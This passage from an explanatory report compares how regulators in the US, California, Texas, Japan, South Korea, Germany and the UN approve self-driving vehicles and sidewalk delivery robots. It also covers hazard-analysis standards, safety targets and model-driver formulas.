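Self-certification requires objective tests because a manufacturer must be able to determine for itself whether its vehicle has passed. But NHTSA will run into the same problems that led the UN drafters to set few fixed tests. A standard might require a car to stop for a dummy pedestrian that steps out at a set distance, but a car that passes every time could still fail to stop for a real person pushing a bicycle. Such a test would still be useful because it would keep out systems that fail even the simple case.

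The UN rules could also influence US law. NHTSA sought public comments on the UN draft in 2026, before the United States voted for GTR 26. If NHTSA adopted the safety-case requirement in GTR 26 without adding a reviewer, each manufacturer would judge its own safety case. The Department of Transportation's national strategy of September 2026 makes a reviewer seem unlikely, because, according to Fischer, the department wants other countries to recognise the American self-certification model.

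The strategy also keeps the existing division between federal and state powers. NHTSA regulates vehicle and equipment safety, and the states handle licensing, registration and traffic law. A federal truck safety agency is separately revising its commercial truck rules, many of which were written for trucks with human drivers.

### California's three steps

California has the most demanding state rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in their current form on 28 April 2026. They cover Levels 3 to 5 and, for the first time, allow driverless trucks weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. A company has to go through three steps in order:

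1. It tests with a safety driver behind the wheel. A light vehicle must cover at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode, and a heavy one 500,000.
2. It applies for a driverless testing permit, describing its safety case. With that permit it must cover the same distance again with nobody in the driver's seat.
3. It applies for a deployment permit, which allows commercial use. The DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury".

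Before deployment, a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles and a heavy truck at least a million, while a low-speed vehicle needs only 10,000 at each testing stage. Covington notes that only 200,000 of the truck's million miles have to be in California. The rest can come from other states if the operational design domain (ODD) was the same or comparable. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules and responds to comments on them, describes a comparable ODD as similar in features such as road type, speed, climate and road markings. Miles on a flat, dry motorway in Texas might count towards a route through California's Central Valley, but probably not towards a mountain pass in snow.

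The mileage thresholds favour large companies. A company with 50 robotaxis each driving 150 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile stage in a week, while a small developer with one car would need 11 months at the same daily mileage. Both would collect about the same amount of evidence, and the single car's might be better if it drove through more seasons.

The thresholds have also drawn criticism on statistical grounds. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* reports that California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles for a permit. The paper cites research suggesting that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. So 50,000 miles can't show that a robotaxi is as safe as a human driver, though it can expose a system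 that brakes for shadows or gets stuck at roundabouts. The requirement makes sense as a filter for obvious faults, and the first stage has the advantage of a safety driver to catch them.

A company that has passed all three steps still needs a permit modification for seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. Covington warns that modifications bring further mileage, safety-case and paperwork requirements.

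Heavy vehicles face extra limits. Driverless heavy trucks may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stations. The DMV first wanted a list of every such road but dropped the idea after companies objected that the list would be a burden to maintain. Heavy passenger vehicles remain banned, except for small buses that weigh less than 14,001 pounds, carry no more than 15 people and operate in partnership with a public body or a university. If the shuttle between the railway station and the hospital weighed 12,000 pounds, its maker would need a partner such as the local transit agency.

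To run a robotaxi service in California, a company needs a DMV permit and must meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged. When Zoox received its federal exemption, it was still working with regulators in California and Nevada to meet their requirements for paid rides, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

### How California reviews the safety case

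The safety case is the most important part of the new rules because it lets someone outside the company question the evidence before launch. The description of the safety case has to explain how the evidence supports safety in 14 areas, by Covington's count. These include component failures, hazards that arise even when every component works, cybersecurity, day-to-day operations, and risks specific to machine learning, which the DMV calls AI safety.

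The DMV does not prescribe a standard for any of this. It argues in the *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single standard covers automated driving systems, so manufacturers should explain which standards and methods they used. A developer that uses learned perception must therefore address its particular risks, but the developer and the DMV have no agreed threshold for when the evidence is good enough, and the rules do not define "unreasonable risk."

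That leaves much to the department's judgement, and a motor vehicle agency may have few people who can assess a neural network. The rules let it consult outside experts. Companies worried that these experts might reveal trade secrets, and the DMV answered that contracts would require the experts to keep the information confidential. This seems reasonable, though the public sees little of the evidence.

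Commenters also objected to how much the DMV was asking for, and it gave way on several points:

- Companies describe how their evidence supports the safety case and don't have to hand over all of it.
- They don't have to report every material change to the safety case within 10 business days, as the DMV had first proposed. The DMV can ask for an updated description when it wants one.
- They no longer report disengagements, which are occasions when autonomous mode switches off or the test driver takes over.

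Disengagement counts were a poor measure of safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers, which could make a cautious company look worse than a reckless one. Test reports now cover only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This definition may not include the most important case for perception, in which the equipment works normally but the network fails to notice a cyclist and the safety driver brakes. If companies read the definition narrowly, the DMV could stop receiving reports of these errors.

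### Texas and Arizona

Texas and Arizona rely mostly on companies' own declarations. Arizona's 2021 law allows driverless operation once a company has submitted a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that, among other things, the vehicle can obey traffic law and reach a safe state if the system fails. A 2025 Texas law requires commercial driverless operators to get an authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, but the department bases it mainly on a similar statement from the company. Neither state sets a minimum number of test miles or requires the company to submit a safety case for review.

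This approach has let companies start sooner. Sidley points out that driverless trucking made much progress in Texas while California's old weight limit kept driverless trucks off the road there. Supporters can argue that states lose little by skipping California's requirements, since 50,000 miles prove little and officials may not be able to judge a safety case. Early launches also produce the driverless miles needed to find out how safe the technology is. Companies have good reason to be careful if they expect to pay for their crashes and can lose their right to operate after a bad one.

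The main argument against self-certification is that no one else checks whether the ADS is ready. Federal law makes no one responsible for assessing driving competence, so if a state accepts the company's statement, the company is the only judge. A careful company might do this well, but one that is short of money or behind its rivals has a reason to launch early, which exposes other road users to a test they never agreed to join. The advocacy group leader Cathy Chase told Axios that "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". That is too sweeping for Waymo, which has a long driverless record, but a new entrant in Texas may have none.

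Heavy trucks increase the danger because one mistake at motorway speed can kill several people. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to deployment. California's approach is stricter, but the state's Teamsters union has still vowed to challenge the new rules in court.

On balance, California's review of the safety case seems worth the effort, though its value depends on whether the DMV is willing to reject a weak case. The mileage thresholds add less. A state could reasonably keep the review and replace the fixed mileage with the testing each safety case calls for, which would differ between a robotaxi in San Francisco and a truck on one desert motorway.

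Congress could take this choice away from the states. The SELF-DRIVE Act, which was before Congress when California finished its rules, would stop states from restricting the introduction of an ADS if its manufacturer has developed a safety case, according to Sidley. The bill would make safety cases important nationwide, but if a manufacturer only has to develop one, and no federal agency has to accept it, California would lose its power to reject a bad safety case without anyone else gaining that power.

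## Rules for low-speed vehicles and sidewalk robots

The same delivery robot can legally be a pedestrian in Pennsylvania and a motor vehicle in Germany. Pennsylvania added these robots to its legal definition of a pedestrian, so companies don't have to register them as vehicles, according to *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021) from PennDOT, the state's transport department. German law counts any powered land vehicle that doesn't run on tracks as a motor vehicle, and a robot needs an exemption if it has no driver's seat.

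Small driverless vehicles usually fall into one of three legal classes, and the class decides what evidence a company must produce:

- A low-speed road vehicle must meet vehicle standards, though fewer than a car.
- A sidewalk robot, which most US laws call a personal delivery device, must stay within limits on such things as weight and speed.
- A machine, such as a robot that works inside a shop, comes under product and workplace safety rules instead of traffic law.

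Because sidewalk robots don't travel mainly on roads, most US states don't treat them as motor vehicles, as the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center explains in *Sharing Spaces with Robots*. A driverless delivery vehicle that uses the road, such as the R2 from the California company Nuro, must meet the federal standards or get an exemption.

Pennsylvania lets sidewalk robots travel at up to 25 mph on some roads and shoulders, which is also the top speed of the federal low-speed vehicle class. Even a 550-pound robot moving at that speed is still legally a pedestrian in the state.

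### Low-speed vehicles on the road

Under US federal rules, a low-speed vehicle has four wheels, a top speed above 20 mph but no higher than 25 mph, and a maximum loaded weight below 3,000 pounds. Many resemble golf carts. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 500 requires them to have lamps, mirrors, a windscreen, a parking brake and seat belts, but they don't have to pass the crash tests that apply to cars. Manufacturers certify compliance themselves, as they do for larger vehicles.

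Nuro's R2 has no room for a driver or passengers, so some of the required equipment would have been useless. In February 2020 NHTSA exempted it from the requirements for mirrors, a windscreen and a rear-view camera display. This was the first exemption NHTSA had given to a vehicle with an automated driving system, and it allowed Nuro to build up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. NHTSA granted it under the provision for low-emission vehicles, which required the agency to find that the exemption wouldn't unreasonably lower safety. The agency also set terms on reporting and on informing local communities.

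The R2 is safer in some ways because it carries no occupants. It can brake as hard as its tyres allow without throwing anyone forward, and nobody inside can be hurt in a crash. But a pedestrian in front of it depends on its perception just as much as one in front of a robotaxi.

According to Sidley, California's threshold for slow vehicles is 10,000 miles per testing stage instead of 50,000. This amounts to less testing even when measured in hours, since 10,000 miles at an average of 12 mph takes about 830 hours, while 50,000 miles at 25 mph takes 2,000. A better defence of the lower threshold is that a slow vehicle's mistakes tend to do less harm.

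An international standard, ISO 22737 (2021), does include tests of driving behaviour. It covers Level 4 systems that follow predefined routes at up to 32 km/h, and its tests check whether a vehicle responds to pedestrians and cyclists in its way. Developers can choose which sensors to use. The shuttle between the railway station and the hospital has a top speed of 40 km/h, which would be too fast for the standard, but its maker could lower the speed to qualify.

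ISO 22737 is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it, and it has the same weakness as any fixed test. Still, none of the US state laws on sidewalk robots discussed below requires as much as this standard does.

### What US states require of sidewalk robots

Washington state has one of the stricter laws. The Revised Code of Washington's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2023) requires a robot to weigh less than 120 pounds without cargo and travel no faster than 6 mph. A person must control or monitor it. It needs brakes that bring it to a "controlled stop" and, at night, front and rear lights visible from 500 feet. The company must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance and report injuries and more serious property damage to local police within 48 hours.

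The company must also certify itself every year by completing the Washington State Department of Licensing's *Personal Delivery Device Registration and Self-Certification* (2019). It answers three yes/no questions: whether it understands that each robot must display an identification number, whether it understands that its registered agent is responsible for traffic infractions, and whether it has the required insurance. It then lists the previous year's incidents and pays $50 per robot.

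This is much weaker than federal self-certification, which at least covers brakes and lamps. A company in Washington could answer all three questions truthfully even if its robot can't detect a child.

Pennsylvania allows much heavier and faster robots but reviews them more closely. They can weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo and travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas, according to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Application* (2020) requires applicants to describe the planned routes, operator training, maintenance inspections and how a police officer can stop the robot. It doesn't require a perception test, although PennDOT can request any further information it reasonably needs.

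For the first 180 days, a Pennsylvania operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. After that, the operator can monitor it remotely, unless the company agrees to wait. This trial period is the closest any of these states comes to a behaviour test, since someone watches how the robot copes with real people, but the robot doesn't have to meet any set standard before remote monitoring begins.

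It's also unclear how far experience in one place counts in another. PennDOT authorised the robot company Avride in the university town of State College in January 2025 and in Philadelphia that September. By late October, it already listed Avride's Philadelphia robots in the remote phase. If the months in State College counted towards this, the robots got much of their supervised practice on sidewalks that may be very different from Philadelphia's.

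Other states have relaxed their limits without adding a perception test. Virginia raised its weight limit from 50 to 500 pounds in 2020, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020). The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* allows robots to travel at 10 mph on sidewalks and forbids them to block public rights-of-way. Arizona used to limit robots to 200 pounds and 7 mph, though local authorities could allow higher speeds, according to Arizona State Senate's *personal delivery devices* (2020). The state now allows 12 mph in pedestrian areas, and Arizona Revised Statutes' *Areas of operation; speed limits* bars cities from setting a limit below 7 mph, the old state maximum.

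These laws rely heavily on human monitoring. Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), for example, requires an operator to be "actively controlling or monitoring" each robot. But the Florida and Washington provisions don't limit how many robots one person may watch or specify how quickly that person must be able to step in. Someone watching 20 video feeds probably wouldn't notice a robot heading for a blind pedestrian, though someone watching only one might.

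Cities can be more cautious where state law allows it. Boston's application terms, summarised in the city's *Sidewalk delivery robots*, call for a speed of about 5 mph, a maximum weight of 150 pounds including cargo, and no more than 12 robots at first. Boston consulted its disability commission before writing them. In Washington state, the City of Auburn requires operators to notify residents and the state's Department of Services for the Blind.

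### Notification in Japan and certification in South Korea

Since April 2023, a company in Japan has been able to run small robots on sidewalks by notifying the prefecture's public safety commission. The national rules appear in *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, the economy ministry (METI)'s outline of the amended traffic law. A robot can be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, not counting its sensors, and must be unable to exceed 6 km/h. The criteria include no weight limit. The robot must give way to pedestrians and carry an emergency stop button that people can easily reach from the front or back.

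In Japan, the company must give notice at least a week before it starts. According to Osaka Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の届出要領について*, it can attach a certificate from a body such as the Robot Delivery Association, an industry group that reviews whether robots can travel safely. A company without a certificate must attach other documents on the robot's structure and performance.

Kagoshima Prefectural Police's circular *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023) explains that a general ban was unnecessary because trials around the country had shown that robots could travel like pedestrians if operators took certain safety measures. But the operator isn't standing beside the robot, so the notice operators file serves mainly to let the police know whom to contact and how to reach them.

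Japan also requires that a remote operator be able to drive the robot forwards and backwards, change its speed and turn it, as well as stop it, as Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024) specifies. One person can operate several robots, and Panasonic (2025) announced approval for a single operator to run 10 at once.

South Korea requires a safety certificate before a robot can use the sidewalk. Certified outdoor robots have had the legal status of pedestrians since November 2023, according to Daum News' *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*. The scheme covers robots that weigh up to 500 kg and travel at up to 15 km/h, according to Smart City Korea's *자율주행 실외 로봇 배송 Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robots* (2023). Operators must have insurance.

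The Korean tests cover behaviour as well as hardware, including whether a robot keeps to its permitted area and how it uses pedestrian crossings. A certificate can restrict where the robot operates. *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) reports that Hyundai's MobED Pro received a certificate in June 2026 that doesn't allow it to use pedestrian crossings. Limiting certificates this way seems better than a simple pass or fail, because a robot that hasn't been shown to cross roads safely may still be safe enough in a park.

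### Germany's case-by-case exemptions

Germany has no legal category for sidewalk robots, so developers must negotiate with the authorities. *Mobile Robots on Sidewalks* (Thiel, Ziegenbein and colleagues, 2023) describes these negotiations for TaBuLa-LOG, a research project that built two delivery robots and tested them in the town of Lauenburg between 2020 and 2022.

The project kept its robots to 6 km/h, below which German law doesn't require registration, an operating permit or liability insurance. They still had to comply with construction rules for motor vehicles. Experts from the inspection organisation TÜV Nord found that they didn't comply in several ways. They had no seat for the person operating them, for example, and their steering relied on a Bluetooth link to a remote control. The experts concluded that the robots could still operate safely and proposed conditions for an exemption:

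- A trained person with a driving licence and a high-visibility vest must accompany the robot and monitor it constantly in automated mode.
- The robot must stop if the Bluetooth connection becomes unstable or breaks.
- It must record driving data, and carry lights, reflectors and a tall red flag.

At first, someone from the development team also had to watch the perception and planning software for unexpected behaviour. The robots couldn't operate in darkness, heavy rain, snow, ice or heavy fog.

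A second exemption was necessary because German traffic law requires vehicles to use the road. The authorities allowed manual and remote-controlled driving on sidewalks throughout the town. They agreed to consider automated driving only in specific areas next to roads with speed limits of 30 km/h or less.

This process involved a far closer examination of the robots than Washington's form would have required. The team developed them under two car safety standards, ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur without a fault, such as a sensor missing a pedestrian. But the authorities relied on a person walking alongside, and the project classed its robots as Level 2 for that reason. The authorities therefore didn't have to determine whether the robots' perception was safe without someone watching. A company would struggle to run a delivery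 business with an employee beside every robot.

The systems compare as follows.

| Place | Weight limit | Sidewalk speed limit | Step before use | Test of perception or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Under 120 lb (54 kg) without cargo | 6 mph (10 km/h) | Annual self-certification | None |
| Pennsylvania | 550 lb (249 kg) without cargo | 12 mph (19 km/h) | Annual state authorisation | None, but close supervision for 180 days |
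| Virginia | 500 lb (227 kg) | 10 mph (16 km/h) | None in the state statute | None |
| Japan | None, but size limits | 6 km/h | Notice to the prefecture | Optional industry review |
| South Korea | 500 kg | 15 km/h | Safety certificate | Yes, for behaviour |
| Germany (TaBuLa-LOG) | None specific to robots | 6 km/h to avoid registration | Two exemptions | Expert assessment, with a person alongside |

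### How much energy a slow robot carries

The case for light regulation is that a small, slow robot can't hit anyone very hard. Washington limits sidewalk robots to 120 pounds (54.4 kg) and 6 mph (2.68 metres per second), and a robot at both limits has about 196 joules of kinetic energy. A 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h has about 193,000 joules, nearly a thousand times as much. An 80 kg adult jogging at 6 mph has about 290 joules, more than the robot.

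At 10 mph, the same robot has about 544 joules of kinetic energy, nearly three times as much. A robot at Pennsylvania's sidewalk limits of 550 pounds and 12 mph has about 3,600 joules, 18 times the Washington figure. These figures leave out cargo, which neither state counts towards the weight limit.

Streeter (2026) explains in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that the delivery company Serve Robotics also considers collision energy when it sets a robot's weight, top speed and braking. Its robots brake at roughly 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. Once braking starts, they need about 0.7 metres to stop from 6 mph and about 2 metres from 10 mph. The US statutes require brakes but don't set a stopping distance.

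So it's reasonable to require less evidence for a sidewalk robot than for a robotaxi. But the calculation covers only the harm from a robot running into someone. People can also trip over a robot, even a parked one with no kinetic energy. When a 70 kg adult trips and falls, the fall releases around 600 joules, three times the kinetic energy of the heaviest, fastest robot Washington allows.

A robot can also cause a crash in which most of the energy comes from other vehicles. If it rolls off the kerb into traffic, a driver may swerve into another car or a cyclist. No limit on the robot's mass and speed can prevent this. The robot's perception system has to recognise the edge of the road and the traffic on it.

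### Collisions and blocked sidewalks

In one of the best-documented injuries, an Uber Eats robot built by Avride collided with a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane in October 2025. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that the cyclist suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, and that the robot appeared to leave the scene immediately, until a bystander stopped it.

Avride's robots in Jersey City weigh up to 55 pounds and travel at up to 5 mph, so this one probably had at most about 62 joules of kinetic energy, well within even Washington's limits. A cyclist and bicycle weighing 85 kg together would have about 1,200 joules at 12 mph. The cyclist's own speed may have caused most of the injury, but the crash would not have happened if the robot had stayed out of the bike lane.

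The centre also lists CBS News reports of a collision between a robot and a man with cerebral palsy in West Hollywood, and of a petition by hundreds of Chicago residents to pause a pilot programme over safety concerns. Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, wrote in 2019 that a delivery robot had blocked the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road.

The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center says wheelchair users need a corridor at least 36 inches wide. Pennsylvania allows robots 32 inches wide, and on a five-foot sidewalk, a robot of that width leaves only 28 inches even if it keeps to one edge. Slowing the robot down wouldn't help, and a broken-down robot could block the way until somebody collects it. Most state laws also create a problem for blind pedestrians because they require robots to have lights but not to make sounds.

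These cases show that the harm is real, but nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate from them. Journalists tend to cover dramatic crashes and rarely report how many trips went well. Washington's reporting rule would not cover an incident in which a robot trapped a wheelchair user without touching anyone. Pennsylvania collects better data, because companies renewing their authorisation must list accidents and the number of trips each robot made. Even there, a company could report very few accidents while its robots regularly forced people off the sidewalk.

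A fair comparison would also count the risks of the deliveries that robots replace. Smart City Korea reports that 47% of food delivery workers had been in a traffic accident. A robot that replaces a hurried motorbike rider could plausibly make the street safer overall, even if it causes some falls, but the people who benefit may not be the ones whose path it blocks.

Operators say they already manage these risks. Streeter writes that trained supervisors are available while Serve's robots operate, and that a robot immediately alerts one of them if it detects an impact. The company investigates the cause before returning the robot to the street. This approach sounds sensible, but the article gives no collision rates, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. Avride, by contrast, says its robots don't need continuous oversight. If a robot can hit a cyclist and drive on, its developer should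 at least have to show that it can recognise a collision.

Starship, another delivery robot company, has argued for a national definition and a few universal requirements, with cities adapting operations to local conditions (Wray, 2021, *New standards on the way for delivery robots*). Companies would then not have to meet different equipment rules in every city. National rules would work well for lights and brakes, but they could also stop cities from setting a lower speed limit on crowded sidewalks, as Arizona's law partly does.

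### What UL 3300 and ISO 4448 cover

UL 3300 is a safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It covers fire, electric shock and safe autonomous movement around people who may behave unpredictably. According to Vending Connection, the testing company UL Solutions announced in March 2026 that its first certificate for a robot in public environments went to Tally, a robot that scans shop shelves.

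The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has added UL 3300 to the standards it recognises. This could encourage shops to buy certified robots, but it doesn't make certification compulsory for sidewalk delivery, and none of the state laws above requires it. A supermarket aisle has no kerbs, cyclists or traffic, so a certificate for Tally gives little indication of how a robot would manage outside.

The ISO 4448 series is better suited to sidewalks. It covers robots in public areas, including how cities might manage their access to sidewalks and kerbs and how robots should behave around people. Wray reports that its proposed principles included giving way to humans, keeping the distance people normally keep from one another, and being visible or audible to everyone on the sidewalk. An organisation for blind people helped develop the series, but in 2021 no delivery robot company had joined the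 work.

ISO published the first part in 2024 as a technical report that gives an overview. The series is voluntary, and these state laws don't refer to it.

Some of its principles would be fairly easy to turn into tests. An assessor could send a wheelchair user towards a kerb ramp where a robot is waiting and see whether the robot clears the way. The assessor could then try a person with a white cane and an approaching cyclist, and check whether the robot stops and calls its operator after a light bump. These tests would cost little and would detect failures that weight and speed limits can't.

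## Setting the operating limits, the hazards and the safety target

Once a company knows which approval it needs, it has to write down where and when its vehicle will drive, work out what could go wrong there, and decide how much risk is acceptable. The later tests are based on these decisions, so they can miss hazards the company overlooked. For example, a shuttle could pass every test on dry roads and still be dangerous if its makers forgot that part of the route floods.

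### Writing an operational design domain

The European Commission's 2022 regulation breaks an operational design domain (ODD) into scenery such as road layout, environmental conditions, moving elements such as traffic, and operational constraints. The details given here predate its amendment in March 2026. For the shuttle between the railway station and the hospital, a first draft of the ODD might read:

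- the 3 km route between the two stops, and no other roads
- a top speed of 40 km/h
- daylight or working street lights
- rain up to 5 mm per hour, with no snow or ice
- ordinary town traffic, including cyclists, parked vans and people who cross anywhere

"No heavy rain" would be a poor entry because it doesn't specify exactly when the shuttle must stop. A limit of "5 mm per hour" works only if the shuttle can measure rain or an operator measures it. The Commission's rules therefore require the ADS itself to recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light level and lane markings.

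The speed limit should be based on how far the sensors can reliably detect obstacles. With a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle needs about 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If spray or a dirty lens cut reliable detection to 15 metres, it would have to slow to about 33 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the manufacturer to base the system's declared top speed on its forward detection range and to allow for sensors getting worse with age.

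A company can exclude a condition from the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) only if it can keep the shuttle from encountering it, because leaving a likely event out of the document doesn't make the shuttle safer. It can exclude snow by keeping the shuttle in the depot when it snows, but it can't exclude pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans unless a fence keeps them off the road.

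### What happens at the edge

The Commission's rules require an ADS to detect when an ODD condition is no longer met and to anticipate exits from the ODD. At the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

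Suppose the rain passes 5 mm per hour when the shuttle is halfway to the hospital. Stopping at once could block an ambulance, so the shuttle should continue to the next lay-by if it can do so safely. It would then be driving briefly outside its ODD, and the developer needs evidence that it can. A sensible developer would test the shuttle in heavier rain than the ODD allows.

A Level 3 car can also prompt the driver to take over. Regulation No. 157 requires it to do so for planned events, such as a motorway exit, and for unplanned ones, such as missing lane markings.

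The UN's newer rules for automated driving leave some questions open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK asked in September 2026 how to define the stopped state and what a system must do and record after leaving its operational design domain (ODD).

### Hazards from faults: ISO 26262

Developers usually analyse hazards under two standards, ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faults and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a fault. The Lauenburg delivery robot team used both.

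Under ISO 26262, engineers combine each possible malfunction with the driving situations in which it could cause harm. They then rate every combination on three scales:

- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (common), for how often the vehicle is in the situation. It doesn't measure how often the fault occurs.
- Controllability, from C0 to C3, for how easily the driver or someone else could prevent the harm. C3 means that they probably couldn't.

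A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. ASIL D requires the most rigorous development, and the lowest risks need only ordinary quality management. The combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives ASIL D, and each step down on any scale generally lowers the result by one level.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van just as the shuttle's main computer freezes, so no brake command goes out. A pedestrian hit at 40 km/h could die, so the severity is S3. Nobody on board can brake and the pedestrian has hardly any time to jump back, so the controllability is C3. The shuttle passes parked vans on every trip, which suggests an exposure of E4. Together, these ratings would give ASIL D.

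An engineer could get a lower level by describing the situation more narrowly. If "driving past a parked van" becomes "driving past a parked van as someone steps out", exposure might fall to E2 and the level to ASIL B. ISO 26262 warns against splitting situations so finely that the level becomes inappropriately low, but engineers still have to judge when a description is too narrow.

For ASIL D, the team might add a second computer that can stop the shuttle if the first one freezes. The standard also suggests a target that an assessor can check, which is fewer than one random hardware failure that would defeat the safety goal per 100 million hours. Both measures address only equipment failures, and the shuttle could hit the same pedestrian even with every component working.

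### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers cases where the design itself isn't good enough. Engineers look for a weakness in the design and a condition that triggers it. In the van example, the condition is that the van hides the pedestrian from the sensors. The weakness may be that the perception network fails to recognise someone who is half visible, or that the planner drives past the van too fast.

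Suppose the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead of the shuttle, which responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². From 40 km/h, the shuttle needs almost 16 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. From 30 km/h, it needs just under 10 metres and stops in time. The engineers could therefore limit the shuttle to 30 km/h beside parked vans, which would help even if its perception were perfect.

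The Commission's rules are more lenient about hidden pedestrians than visible ones. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the ADS only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The shuttle that kept to 40 km/h would fail even this test, since it would slow by only about 16 km/h.

After changing the design, the team tests the hazardous scenarios it knows about and searches for others. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the aim is to shrink both hazardous groups. Engineers can recreate known hazardous scenarios, for example by pushing a dummy out from behind a parked van on a test track. Unknown ones are harder to deal with when perception is learned, because nobody can check every possible input.

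Some hazardous scenarios will therefore remain after this work. To decide whether the shuttle is ready, the team needs an acceptance criterion, which is a limit on the remaining risk.

### Three kinds of safety target

A safety target can be an absolute rate of harm. The European Commission suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

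A safety target set per hour rather than per mile allows a shuttle averaging 12 mph five times as many deaths per mile as a truck averaging 60 mph. In ten million hours, the shuttle would cover 120 million miles and the truck would cover 600 million.

A second target, often called a positive risk balance, is for the vehicle to cause less harm overall than human drivers do. In a 2020 presentation, Ciuffo showed similar UN draft wording, under which the system should "achieve a neutral or positive risk balance". The slide also included the question "How to assess this?" after that wording.

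The third target, from the UN rules, is to match a competent and careful human driver. This can be much stricter than matching the average driver. Suppose drunk, tired or distracted people do 10% of driving and cause 40% of crashes. The other 90% of driving then causes 60% of crashes, so its crash rate is two-thirds of the average. An ADS that crashed 20% less often than average would reduce crashes but still crash more often than the careful drivers.

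The careful-driver target has the advantage that an ADS can't meet it just by being safer than a drunk driver. But an ADS that fell slightly short of the target could still prevent many crashes by replacing bad drivers, and a strict regulator would keep it off the road. The target is also harder to measure, because crash statistics include every kind of driver and don't identify the careful ones.

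The draft guidance to UN Regulation No. 185 describes two broad ways to show that an ADS meets this target. A manufacturer can compare its ADS with a reference driver or with the behaviour expected of a careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs reports that manufacturers can also combine approaches, but must take account of national differences. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

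This freedom lets a manufacturer choose the comparison that makes its system look best. The models available for motorways show how much that choice can matter.

### Model drivers and the safe distance

Regulation No. 157 says that an activated system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. For cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, it gives a direct rule. Let v be the closing speed in metres per second. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, measured when the other car's wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, is greater than

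v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

This amounts to a 0.35-second delay followed by braking at 6 m/s². The rule applies if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

The regulation also offers two models of a human driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. The competent and careful driver model (CCDM) works in steps:

1. The driver notices a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
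2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. If the time to collision is under 2 seconds, braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates trouble. It checks whether the other car is moving sideways on a possible collision course and whether the gap is large enough. Its reaction time is 0.75 seconds. It brakes gently at first, at up to 4 m/s², and goes up to 6 m/s² only when a crash is close. "Fuzzy" refers to the model's gradual scale between safe and unsafe.

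Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by the driving-technology company Mobileye, starts from the duty of care in law. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that driving would be impossible if drivers had to assume the extreme worst about everyone else, so they make reasonable assumptions instead. RSS turns these assumptions into a minimum safe distance behind another car:

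d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at a rate of up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

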